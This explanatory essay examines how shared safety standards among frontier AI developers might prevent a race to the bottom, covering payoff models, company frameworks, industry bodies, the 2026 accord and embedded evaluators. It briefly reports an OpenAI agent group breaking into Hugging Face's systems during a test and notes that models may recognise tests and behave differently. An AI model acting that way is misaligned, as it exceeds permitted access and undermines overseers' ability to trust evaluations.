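# Shared safety standards among frontier AI developers as a check on races to the bottom

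## Why competition can erode safety, and what a common standard would change

Frontier AI developers, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known, build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Before releasing a model, they test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and they build safeguards against such uses. This work takes money and time, and a rival that does less of it can release sooner. In a race to the bottom, each company lowers its precautions because it expects the others to lower theirs, and all may end up with riskier products than any of them wanted.

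One proposed remedy is a shared safety standard, a written requirement on testing, safeguards, security or reporting that several competing developers agree to meet. If all the serious competitors meet the same requirement, none gains an advantage by dropping it. Researchers were discussing the idea by 2019. By late 2026 it had reached industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, as well as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six companies signed that September.

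A pacing agreement differs from a safety standard because it limits how fast AI capabilities grow or reach the market. It would hold a company back even if its model passed every test, whereas a safety standard lets the company build as capable a model as it likes, provided it does the required testing and protection. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), made this distinction in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that investment in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies must also slow the improvement of their models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, likewise lists common frameworks for transparency and accountability under one heading and pacing under another.

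In practice, pacing and safety standards can overlap. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI presented its *People must remain in control of the future* as a starting point for shared safety standards. OpenAI wants "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, as quoted in a commentary of the same name (Downes, 2026). That is pacing. OpenAI also wants developers to show that their safeguards suffice before they pass each new capability threshold. That is a safety standard, though it would slow any developer that could not meet it. Downes thought the proposals as a whole amounted to having no limits.

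### Why ordinary incentives may fall short

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then researchers at OpenAI, made the fullest early case for cooperation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They begin with why even a company that cares only about profit has reason to be careful. Customers avoid unsafe products or pay less for them, injured people sue, and regulators impose rules. These forces work tolerably well for cars and medicines, but the researchers expect them to work less well for AI.

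Competition can erode safety partly because buyers cannot tell which models are safer, and so cannot reward the safer supplier. A buyer cannot inspect a complex model for safety any more than an airline passenger can inspect flight software. The developer may not know how safe its model is either, since neural networks are hard to interpret and nobody can test every possible input. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor way to find out when a failure might be catastrophic or irreversible.

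Many of the harms also fall on people who never bought the product. A biased tool for pre-trial risk assessment hurts the accused, but the customer is the court. Liability law can make developers pay for some of this harm, but it works poorly for diffuse harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so it gives too little weight to the largest disasters. Regulation could address these problems, but regulators would need to understand a fast-moving technology in detail, and companies can move to friendlier jurisdictions. In 2019 there was little regulation aimed at AI. That has changed somewhat, and California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

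Competition further weakens these incentives. If one company shifts money from safety testing to faster development, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's worsens, so the others have a reason to do the same. Once they all have, their relative positions are roughly unchanged, but their systems are more dangerous. Drug companies also gain from speed, but Askell and colleagues argue that they do not race to the bottom in this way because regulation, liability and market pressure have already raised the bottom to a level most people accept.

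The argument holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Its proponents concede that it may not, because late entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. The argument also depends, less obviously, on the companies themselves preferring that all of them be careful. If most of the harm falls on outsiders, the companies might do better when all of them cut corners. They would then have no common problem to solve by agreement, and only outside pressure would help.

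### What changes the calculation

This example illustrates what an agreement has to achieve. Two firms are developing similar models, and each decides whether to take precautions or cut corners. The table gives one firm's payoff, which covers profit, reputation and anything else it values. The same payoffs apply to its rival.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 3 | 1 |
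| Firm cuts corners | 4 | 2 |

If its rival is careful, the firm gets 4 points by cutting corners and 3 by taking care. If its rival is careless, the firm gets 2 by cutting corners and 1 by taking care. The firm therefore gets one more point by cutting corners, whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma: both cut corners and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were careful.

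If an inspector punishes corner-cutting, the expected penalty is the chance of detection times the size of the penalty, and the firm subtracts it from both numbers in the bottom row. Once the expected penalty exceeds 1, taking care gives the firm a higher payoff whether or not its rival cuts corners. An inspector who catches half of all breaches needs a penalty above 2. One who catches a quarter needs a penalty above 4, the full payoff to a firm that cuts corners while its rival takes care.

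Suppose instead that there is no penalty, but that the lone corner-cutter gets only 2.5, perhaps because large customers refuse to buy a model that falls short of the standard. Taking care is now the better choice against a careful rival (3 against 2.5), though still not against a careless one (1 against 2). If the firm puts the probability that its rival is careful at p, care is worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, and cutting corners is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p. Care is worth more when p is above two-thirds. Credible evidence that the rival is taking precautions may then be enough to make the firm careful, without any penalty. But two firms that distrust each other will both keep cutting corners, because that is the best choice for each if it expects the other to do the same.

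Askell and colleagues use the general form of this table to identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. High trust means a higher p. Shared upside raises the 3 that firms get when both are careful, and shared downside lowers the 2 they get when neither is. Low advantage lowers the 4 that a firm gets by cutting corners alone, and low exposure raises the 1 that a careful firm gets when its rival cuts corners. For example, if the 4 is replaced with 2.5, raising the 1 to 1.5 lowers the trust required for cooperation from two-thirds to one-half.

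A companion summary, OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), gives examples from other industries. A maker of USB connectors gains little by departing from the USB standard, since its product would not fit most devices, so the advantage of defecting is low. When the European Union made lead-free solder a condition of sale, a manufacturer that complied had little to lose to one that did not, so exposure was low. The Three Mile Island accident showed nuclear companies that they shared the downside of a failure at any one of them, and the industry then set up and paid for its own inspection body. Conditions in the connector and solder cases favor cooperation more than those in AI, because a breach there either makes the product useless or keeps it off the market, while an AI model with poor safeguards still works well for most customers.

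"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" recommends four strategies: correcting false beliefs about AI risk and about how far companies' interests conflict, collaborating on safety research, opening AI development to more outside scrutiny, and rewarding companies that meet high standards. The paper stresses that companies could cooperate on safety while still competing on capability and price.

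The caveats from Askell and colleagues show where a written standard would help most. The table has two options, but real precautions come in degrees. A company may skimp without meaning to, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether it has kept its word. If a promise is vague, rivals cannot tell when it has been broken, so they cannot respond. A standard that specifies which tests to run, and when, makes clear what counts as a breach. Clarity also matters when firms meet repeatedly. Askell and colleagues point out that such firms can cooperate out of fear of retaliation, so a one-off game makes the problem look harder than it is. In the original example, a firm that expects a single breach to end cooperation for good will stay careful as long as it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. That works only if the rival notices the breach, and it may fail if AI develops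 so fast that the first round settles the outcome.

Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, treated the temptation to trade safety for speed as a political and institutional problem to be studied alongside the technical work. Peter Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) argued that existing international bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, could build expert consensus and spread it across borders, and that governments and markets could then give force to nominally voluntary standards. Cihon also noted that the standards then being developed dealt mainly with market efficiency and ethics, and that leading AI laboratories that worried about safety were largely absent from the committees.

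### When knowing more makes the race worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a formal model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives developers a reason to be careful about how much they tell one another, even if trust depends on information. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will cause no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

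Suppose two teams can see each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake only by dropping its own safety level to just below s − d. Overtaking is worth about s − d to the follower, and staying behind is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore overtakes whenever s is greater than d/e, so the leader must keep its safety level at or below d/e to stay ahead. With full enmity (e = 1), that limit equals d. When the teams are evenly matched, d is close to zero, and both abandon nearly all precautions.

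If two teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, each chooses a safety level of one-half, assuming full enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the same teams' capabilities are public, the winner's safety level equals the gap between them, which averages one-third, so the chance of disaster rises from one-half to two-thirds. Armstrong and his co-authors found the same pattern more generally. They also found that additional teams and greater enmity raise the danger, especially where risk-taking matters more than skill.

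This result assumes that there is one race with one winner, that each unit of safety takes away a unit of speed, and that the teams can neither make binding agreements nor punish anyone. Askell and colleagues think a perpetual contest to stay ahead is also possible, in which fear of retaliation could restrain the follower. The model also concerns information about how capable a rival is, while in the payoff example it helps to know how careful a rival is. A reporting standard could reveal both, since competitors can also use published results of dangerous-capability tests to judge how close the race has become. This is a reason to prefer standards under which an auditor confirms that a company has taken its precautions without sharing everything the auditor saw.

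### How developers' own policies depend on rivals

Frontier safety frameworks are published policies that set out which dangerous capabilities developers test for and what they do if they find them. Some of these policies make a company's safeguards depend on what its competitors do, which is evidence that the competitive pressure on safety is real.

OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025, when it updated its *Preparedness Framework*. If a rival frontier developer releases a high-risk system with weaker protections than OpenAI's, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its requirements in response to a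 rival, but they still allow it to lower them. The clause drew immediate criticism, Fortune (2025) reported. It may not last, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, shows the company still applying the existing framework to its newest model.

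Anthropic has moved further from its original policy. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor quoted an Anthropic executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem" in which, if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry.

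An appendix to the policy, which resembles the payoff table, lists what Anthropic will do in particular competitive situations once it has a model that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay. The appendix makes no firm promise about a close race against a careless competitor, the case that worries people most. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider"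 pausing in situations the list does not cover. A common standard with credible checks could supply the evidence that competitors have contained the risk, which Anthropic needs before its promise to match their precautions applies.

Google DeepMind said in the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, since superseded, that some protections had much less social value unless the whole field applied them. It added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

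These passages do not prove that any company has weakened a safeguard because of a rival. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and a company that just wanted more freedom could also use competitors as a convenient excuse. Testimony from employees is harder to dismiss on that ground. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies had by July 2026 signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. They cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no laboratory could slow down alone. However, their petition was about pacing, and a company that cannot slow down alone might still be able to improve its safeguards.

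### Can competition pull standards up?

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom but thinks it can also push companies toward safer practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which a careful company changes its rivals' behaviour by example. Other developers can adopt safety techniques once someone has published them. Responsible practices attract talented staff, and rivals then copy them to compete for the same people. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that "almost without fail" those companies soon take more interest in it. Customers and the press sometimes put similar pressure on companies.

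In the terms of the payoff example, this raises the reward for care and makes carelessness less attractive, without any agreement. Amodei admits that setting an example works best when the company doing it is in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. His evidence is his own account of his company's recruiting, and it concerns practices that job candidates can see and care about. Few candidates may choose a company for its security against model theft or the quality of its internal tests.

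Critics reply that copying is slow and that nothing compels the last company to copy. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, and Meta published its own 17 months later. Even that pace may overstate the influence of Anthropic's example, because governments had intervened in between. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The comparison records that sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies, and that four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one.

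The companies also did not all copy the same thing. METR found that all twelve policies included some protections for released models, but only nine defined capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development. Anthropic's policy was one of those eight, but two months later the company dropped its pledge to pause. When a practice spreads by example, companies can also follow each other in dropping it, and those that never adopted it have not broken a commitment.

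Some who share Amodei's diagnosis don't trust the industry's leaders to act on it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race to the bottom makes AI more dangerous and calls the status quo a recipe for the worst outcomes. But he observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed new rules for everyone in it. He asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

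## Who writes the standards, and what they contain

A shared standard often starts as one company's policy. A developer publishes rules for its own models, others write their own versions, an industry body compares them, and a report or joint commitment then sets out what everyone should do. Capability thresholds are the clearest example. A threshold describes a dangerous ability that a model might gain, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and the developer promises extra safeguards once a model has it.

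### From one company's threshold to a common text

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks when governments and companies met at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. Each promised to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, to explain how it would stay below those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy the model if it could not. Each company could choose its own thresholds and was to publish them by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

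In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum counted twelve published frameworks, including those of the Korean company NAVER and the Emirati company G42.

The companies' 2025 policies all based their thresholds for biological weapons on how much a model would help someone, but they differed on who that person was and what the help would let them do. OpenAI's threshold was meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that would let someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. Google DeepMind's was significant help that would make an actor with few resources substantially more able to cause mass casualties. Anthropic's was significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree in making or obtaining such weapons and using them. An actor with few resources may still be highly trained, and someone who can make a known pathogen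 may not be able to kill many people with it. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's.

The Frontier Model Forum found growing agreement on the general structure of frameworks but significant variation in how companies carried them out. A shared standard would have to settle these differences. The Forum began a series of technical reports, including one on thresholds in June 2025, to describe current practice and support later standards. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* describes a May 2025 brief on an "emerging industry consensus" about a core biosafety threshold. A model that reaches this threshold "may require" further assessment, stronger safeguards or both, so the decision stays with each company.

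Companies also need a way to measure whether a model has reached the point where it needs stronger protection. The AI Safety Fund, which the Forum's founding members and several philanthropic donors set up in 2023, supported the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions, with original photographs and microscope images, measure how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Companies that use the same test can compare scores, but they would still have to agree on which score calls for stronger protection.

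### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The FMF's annual report lists one board member from each of the six companies, and most of these members are policy or public-affairs executives. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. Nvidia and xAI, which both signed the White House Accord, have no seat on the board.

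Member fees fund the Frontier Model Forum, which does not lobby, according to its *Our mission*. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The AI Safety Fund, which is funded separately, awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to July 2026. The technical reports cover capability assessments, thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and cyber risk management. The more recent briefs deal with newer problems, such as securing AI agents and testing models in several languages.

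In March 2025 all the member companies signed an agreement to exchange information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions, and data poisoning, which is tampering with the material a model learns from.
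- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members may share the identity of a likely attacker or the method of attack.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Sharing under the agreement is voluntary, open only to members, and limited to information about major risks to national security or public safety. The FMF spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. A company that discovers a jailbreak affecting its rivals' models can now warn them through an agreed channel.

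Whether the agreement makes a race safer depends partly on which category members use. A warning about a jailbreak helps rivals fix a weakness. Rivals may also learn from news of a dangerous capability how far ahead a competitor is, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model such knowledge makes teams take more risks. A separate FMF brief from March 2025 suggests a way to limit this problem for biological tests by sorting results into those for the public, those for trusted experts only and those a company should keep private.

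In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It planned a pilot with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. The update gives neither the number of exchanges nor an example of a safeguard that changed as a result, so outsiders cannot judge how much members tell one another.

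The agreement is also not a system for reporting accidents. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, argues that these three activities serve different purposes and that combining them could produce rules that are too broad to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight.

### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI (PAI) has a much wider membership. Large technology companies founded it in 2016, and its partners now also include universities, civil society groups and news organisations. These partners help write its guidance, so people affected by AI have a say in it as well as the companies that sell it.

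PAI released its Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment in October 2023. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses. The guidance sorts models by capability and by how the developer releases them, from keeping a model in-house to letting anyone download it, and its recommended precautions depend on the combination. For frontier models, PAI advised developers to start with staged releases and restricted access, and to consider open release only once they were confident in their safeguards. The FMF's work on thresholds addresses when a model becomes dangerous, while PAI's guidance also addresses how the form of release affects that danger.

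PAI's later work on frontier safety covers AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. In a 2025 report on detecting agents' failures in real time, PAI recommended closer monitoring when the stakes are high, actions are hard to undo, or an agent has access to powerful tools. The report is more about the safety of systems in use than about the dangerous-capability tests in company frameworks. PAI's recommendations, like the FMF's, are voluntary.

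### The schemes of autumn 2026

In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and AI was also doing more of the work of building its successors. Amodei gave these as his two reasons for proposing a three-step plan in his September essay:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step and asked governments to require it of other companies.
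2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei thinks some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

The steps need not happen in order. Amodei's second step combines a safety standard with a pacing agreement, and companies could adopt the standard without agreeing on pacing.

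Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing a body that could write such standards. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. He modelled it on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokers. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

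Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight. They hoped to launch the group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of the year or early in 2027.

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a detailed Chinese-language account of that report, lists four planned functions for SAFA: supporting outside testing before release, setting rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specifying how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certifying independent auditors. The third could affect thresholds most, because it could turn the differently worded promises made after Seoul into one requirement.

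The companies first wanted federal oversight. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but according to 李, the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the failure to a lack of support within the administration. These explanations could both be true. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

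In late September, the working group had not yet settled SAFA's membership rules or enforcement powers, whether SAFA should run its own tests, or how it would divide the work with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The group's candidates for scientific adviser included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano, but it had not yet approached everyone on its list. There was no sign of a public launch by early December.

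The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came five days after the SAFA report. President Trump signed it on September 29 alongside Amodei, Meta's Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Huang, xAI's Musk, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. Zuckerberg and Huang had thus accepted a voluntary arrangement after opposing a federal one. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, which calls for four layers of control:

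1. The company sets up "robust internal controls" to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from gaining unintended access to technical systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work "as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
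4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and that the text allows for laws to follow eventually. The accord creates no new legal requirements. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump called it morally binding, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

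The four layers specify who should check a company's controls more clearly than what those controls must achieve. An auditor checks whether the controls work as intended, but the company decides what they are meant to do. If one company plans to test a model for two months before release and another plans to test for two days, both could pass by following their own plans. The accord could therefore make companies' promises more reliable without removing the advantage of promising less. Removing that advantage would take a more detailed text, which the regular meetings might produce.

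On December 4 the Ditchley Foundation published the Dumfries House Principles, which set out broad human values without prescribing regulation. The principles grew out of a meeting of AI leaders convened by King Charles (Ditchley Foundation, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026).

### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who is covered | How specific it is | Whether it binds |
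|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Governments and companies | Sixteen companies, later twenty | Calls for thresholds, but each company sets its own | No legal force |
| FMF briefs and reports | Six member companies | Any developer that chooses to use them | Detailed on methods and current practice | No |
| FMF information-sharing agreement | Six member companies | The same six | Three categories of information | Signed, but sharing is voluntary |
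| PAI guidance | Companies, civil society and academics | Any developer of foundation models | Precautions vary with capability and form of release | No |
| SAFA, as planned | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic so far | Undecided | Would set standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Undecided |
| White House Accord | The president and six companies | The six companies | Four layers of control, without thresholds | Morally, in Trump's view; no legal force |

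Companies do not have to commit to anything in the most detailed texts, and the commitments that chief executives have signed let each company decide the details. A company can commit to something specific by copying a common threshold into its own framework. If the company is a large developer, California's Senate Bill 53 would then require it to comply with that threshold.

### Does consensus only write down what everyone already does?

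Competitors who write rules by consensus have a reason to choose rules they already meet. Suppose five developers test their models for 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9 weeks before release, and none will accept a minimum longer than its current practice. If all five must agree, the minimum will be 2 weeks, and nobody will have to change. If three votes are enough, the minimum can rise to 5 weeks, but if membership is voluntary, the two developers that test for less may leave rather than comply.

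The FMF looks vulnerable to this objection because its members fund it and fill its board, and much of its work describes what they already do. 李 reports that one person who had worked with the FMF doubted that a body like SAFA would solve the underlying problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution.

However, the example assumes that no company would accept a standard stricter than its current practice. The company that tests for 2 weeks may do so only because it fears losing to the others. In that case, it might agree to 5 weeks if the same rule bound them all, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If it tests for 2 weeks because it thinks further tests are useless, it would still refuse.

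The Seoul summit is some evidence that a common promise can move companies beyond their existing practice. Only a few had published a framework before the summit, and twelve had within a year. But governments convened the summit, and publishing a policy is far easier than delaying a model. Three of the twelve policies that METR compared lack capability thresholds, so a standard that required thresholds would make some companies do more, even if it only described what the others already did. Such a standard would also make it easier to notice when a company lowered its protections.

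People outside the companies can also ask them to do more than they do now. In October 2026 the UK government published the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which warns that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially during development. The institute offered to help companies develop better practices that could later inform formal standards. It does not seek to impose them, so companies can still reject the expensive parts.

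### Developers outside the group

Even a demanding standard may fail if serious competitors stay outside it. In the earlier payoff example, a firm gains one point by cutting corners, so an expected penalty above 1 keeps it careful. Suppose a careless outsider takes half a point's worth of business from careful firms but none from careless ones. The gain from cutting corners rises to 1.5, so the expected penalty must now exceed 1.5. A voluntary body has trouble imposing such a penalty because its members can leave.

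The current schemes leave large gaps. 李 reports that SAFA would probably not evaluate Meta or many open-source developers in its first round, though it could cover them later if their models became capable enough. None of the twelve companies that had published frameworks by 2025 was Chinese, although Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments. Several Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Users can remove the safeguards from such a model, and the developer cannot recall it. In November 2026, British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible releases among the gaps in the country's oversight (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

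Some outsiders object for the opposite reason, that the leading companies might impose rules on them. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times reported that he accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes "who writes them" and whose interests they protect. Cohere has published its own safety framework, so his complaint is probably not resistance to all precautions. Including smaller developers in the drafting would answer part of it. Applying expensive requirements only to models above a capability threshold, as SAFA's planners intend, would also help, provided the threshold is not set merely to suit the leading companies.

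Defenders of a partial standard can reply that developers outside it matter only to the extent that they can take customers from those who follow it. A developer whose models are much weaker puts little pressure on the leaders, and a requirement to test a model burdens the leaders less than a requirement to slow down. Large customers and governments could also refuse to buy models that fall short, much as the European Union did with products containing lead solder. That would affect foreign developers who want those sales, but it would not stop someone from downloading an open-weight model for private use.

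How much a partial standard achieves also depends on the danger. If Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse to help with a biological weapon, a would-be attacker can turn to any other model that is capable enough and has weaker safeguards, so the protection is only as good as that model's. But a company that contains its own agents better makes an accident such as the Hugging Face break-in less likely, whatever its rivals do.

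## How compliance is checked and enforced

A shared standard restrains a company only if breaking it is likely to hurt the company. Suppose a standard requires three weeks of biological-weapons tests before a company's own staff start using a new model, and one company stops after a week. The rule must be clear enough that one week plainly breaks it. Someone outside the company must be able to see the test records and must report the shortfall. The resulting harm to the company must then outweigh what it gained by skipping two weeks of tests.

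The chance that a breach is punished is the product of the chances at each step in this chain. If an inspector has an 80% chance of seeing the records, reports half of the breaches they reveal, and half of those reports lead to a penalty, the company faces a one-in-five chance of punishment. In the earlier payoff example, where a firm gains one point by cutting corners, the penalty would have to exceed five points to deter it.

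This process can fail at any step. The drafters may require "adequate testing" when they could have specified three weeks of testing. The company may show the inspector a finished model but nothing about how it was trained. An inspector who depends on the company for work may soften a finding. A published finding may have no consequences for the company if customers ignore it and no regulator acts.

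### Company reports, audits and embedded evaluators

The easiest check is a company's report on itself. The company knows its models best, but it also chooses what to disclose. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR was allowed to read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public version is consistent with the private one, but it made the company look further from doubling its research speed than its own staff believed.

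An external auditor can catch such differences if it sees the right material. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that access is insufficient. A model can do damage while only the company's staff are using it. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo is becoming an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test, which supports the claim that a model can do damage before release.

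Embedded evaluators are outsiders with employee-like access. They can observe a model's training, follow the decisions about it and question the people who make them. In the three-week test example, an embedded evaluator could see when the tests started and stopped, and whether anyone had objected to ending them early. An auditor who arrived at the end would have to rely on whatever records the company had kept.

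### What Anthropic's evaluators can see and publish

Anthropic began giving a METR team this kind of access in October 2026, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. It also uses the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

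METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was deleted.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks after the announcement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, a broader power than it had described in October. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and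 could not discuss.

The redactions have a reasonable purpose, since news of a rival's progress can intensify a race, but they also mean that outsiders have to take METR's judgement on trust. There is some sign that METR uses its independence to report conclusions its host may not welcome. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

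### Who pays the evaluators

Donations fund METR, which takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept large amounts of free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its research and evaluations.

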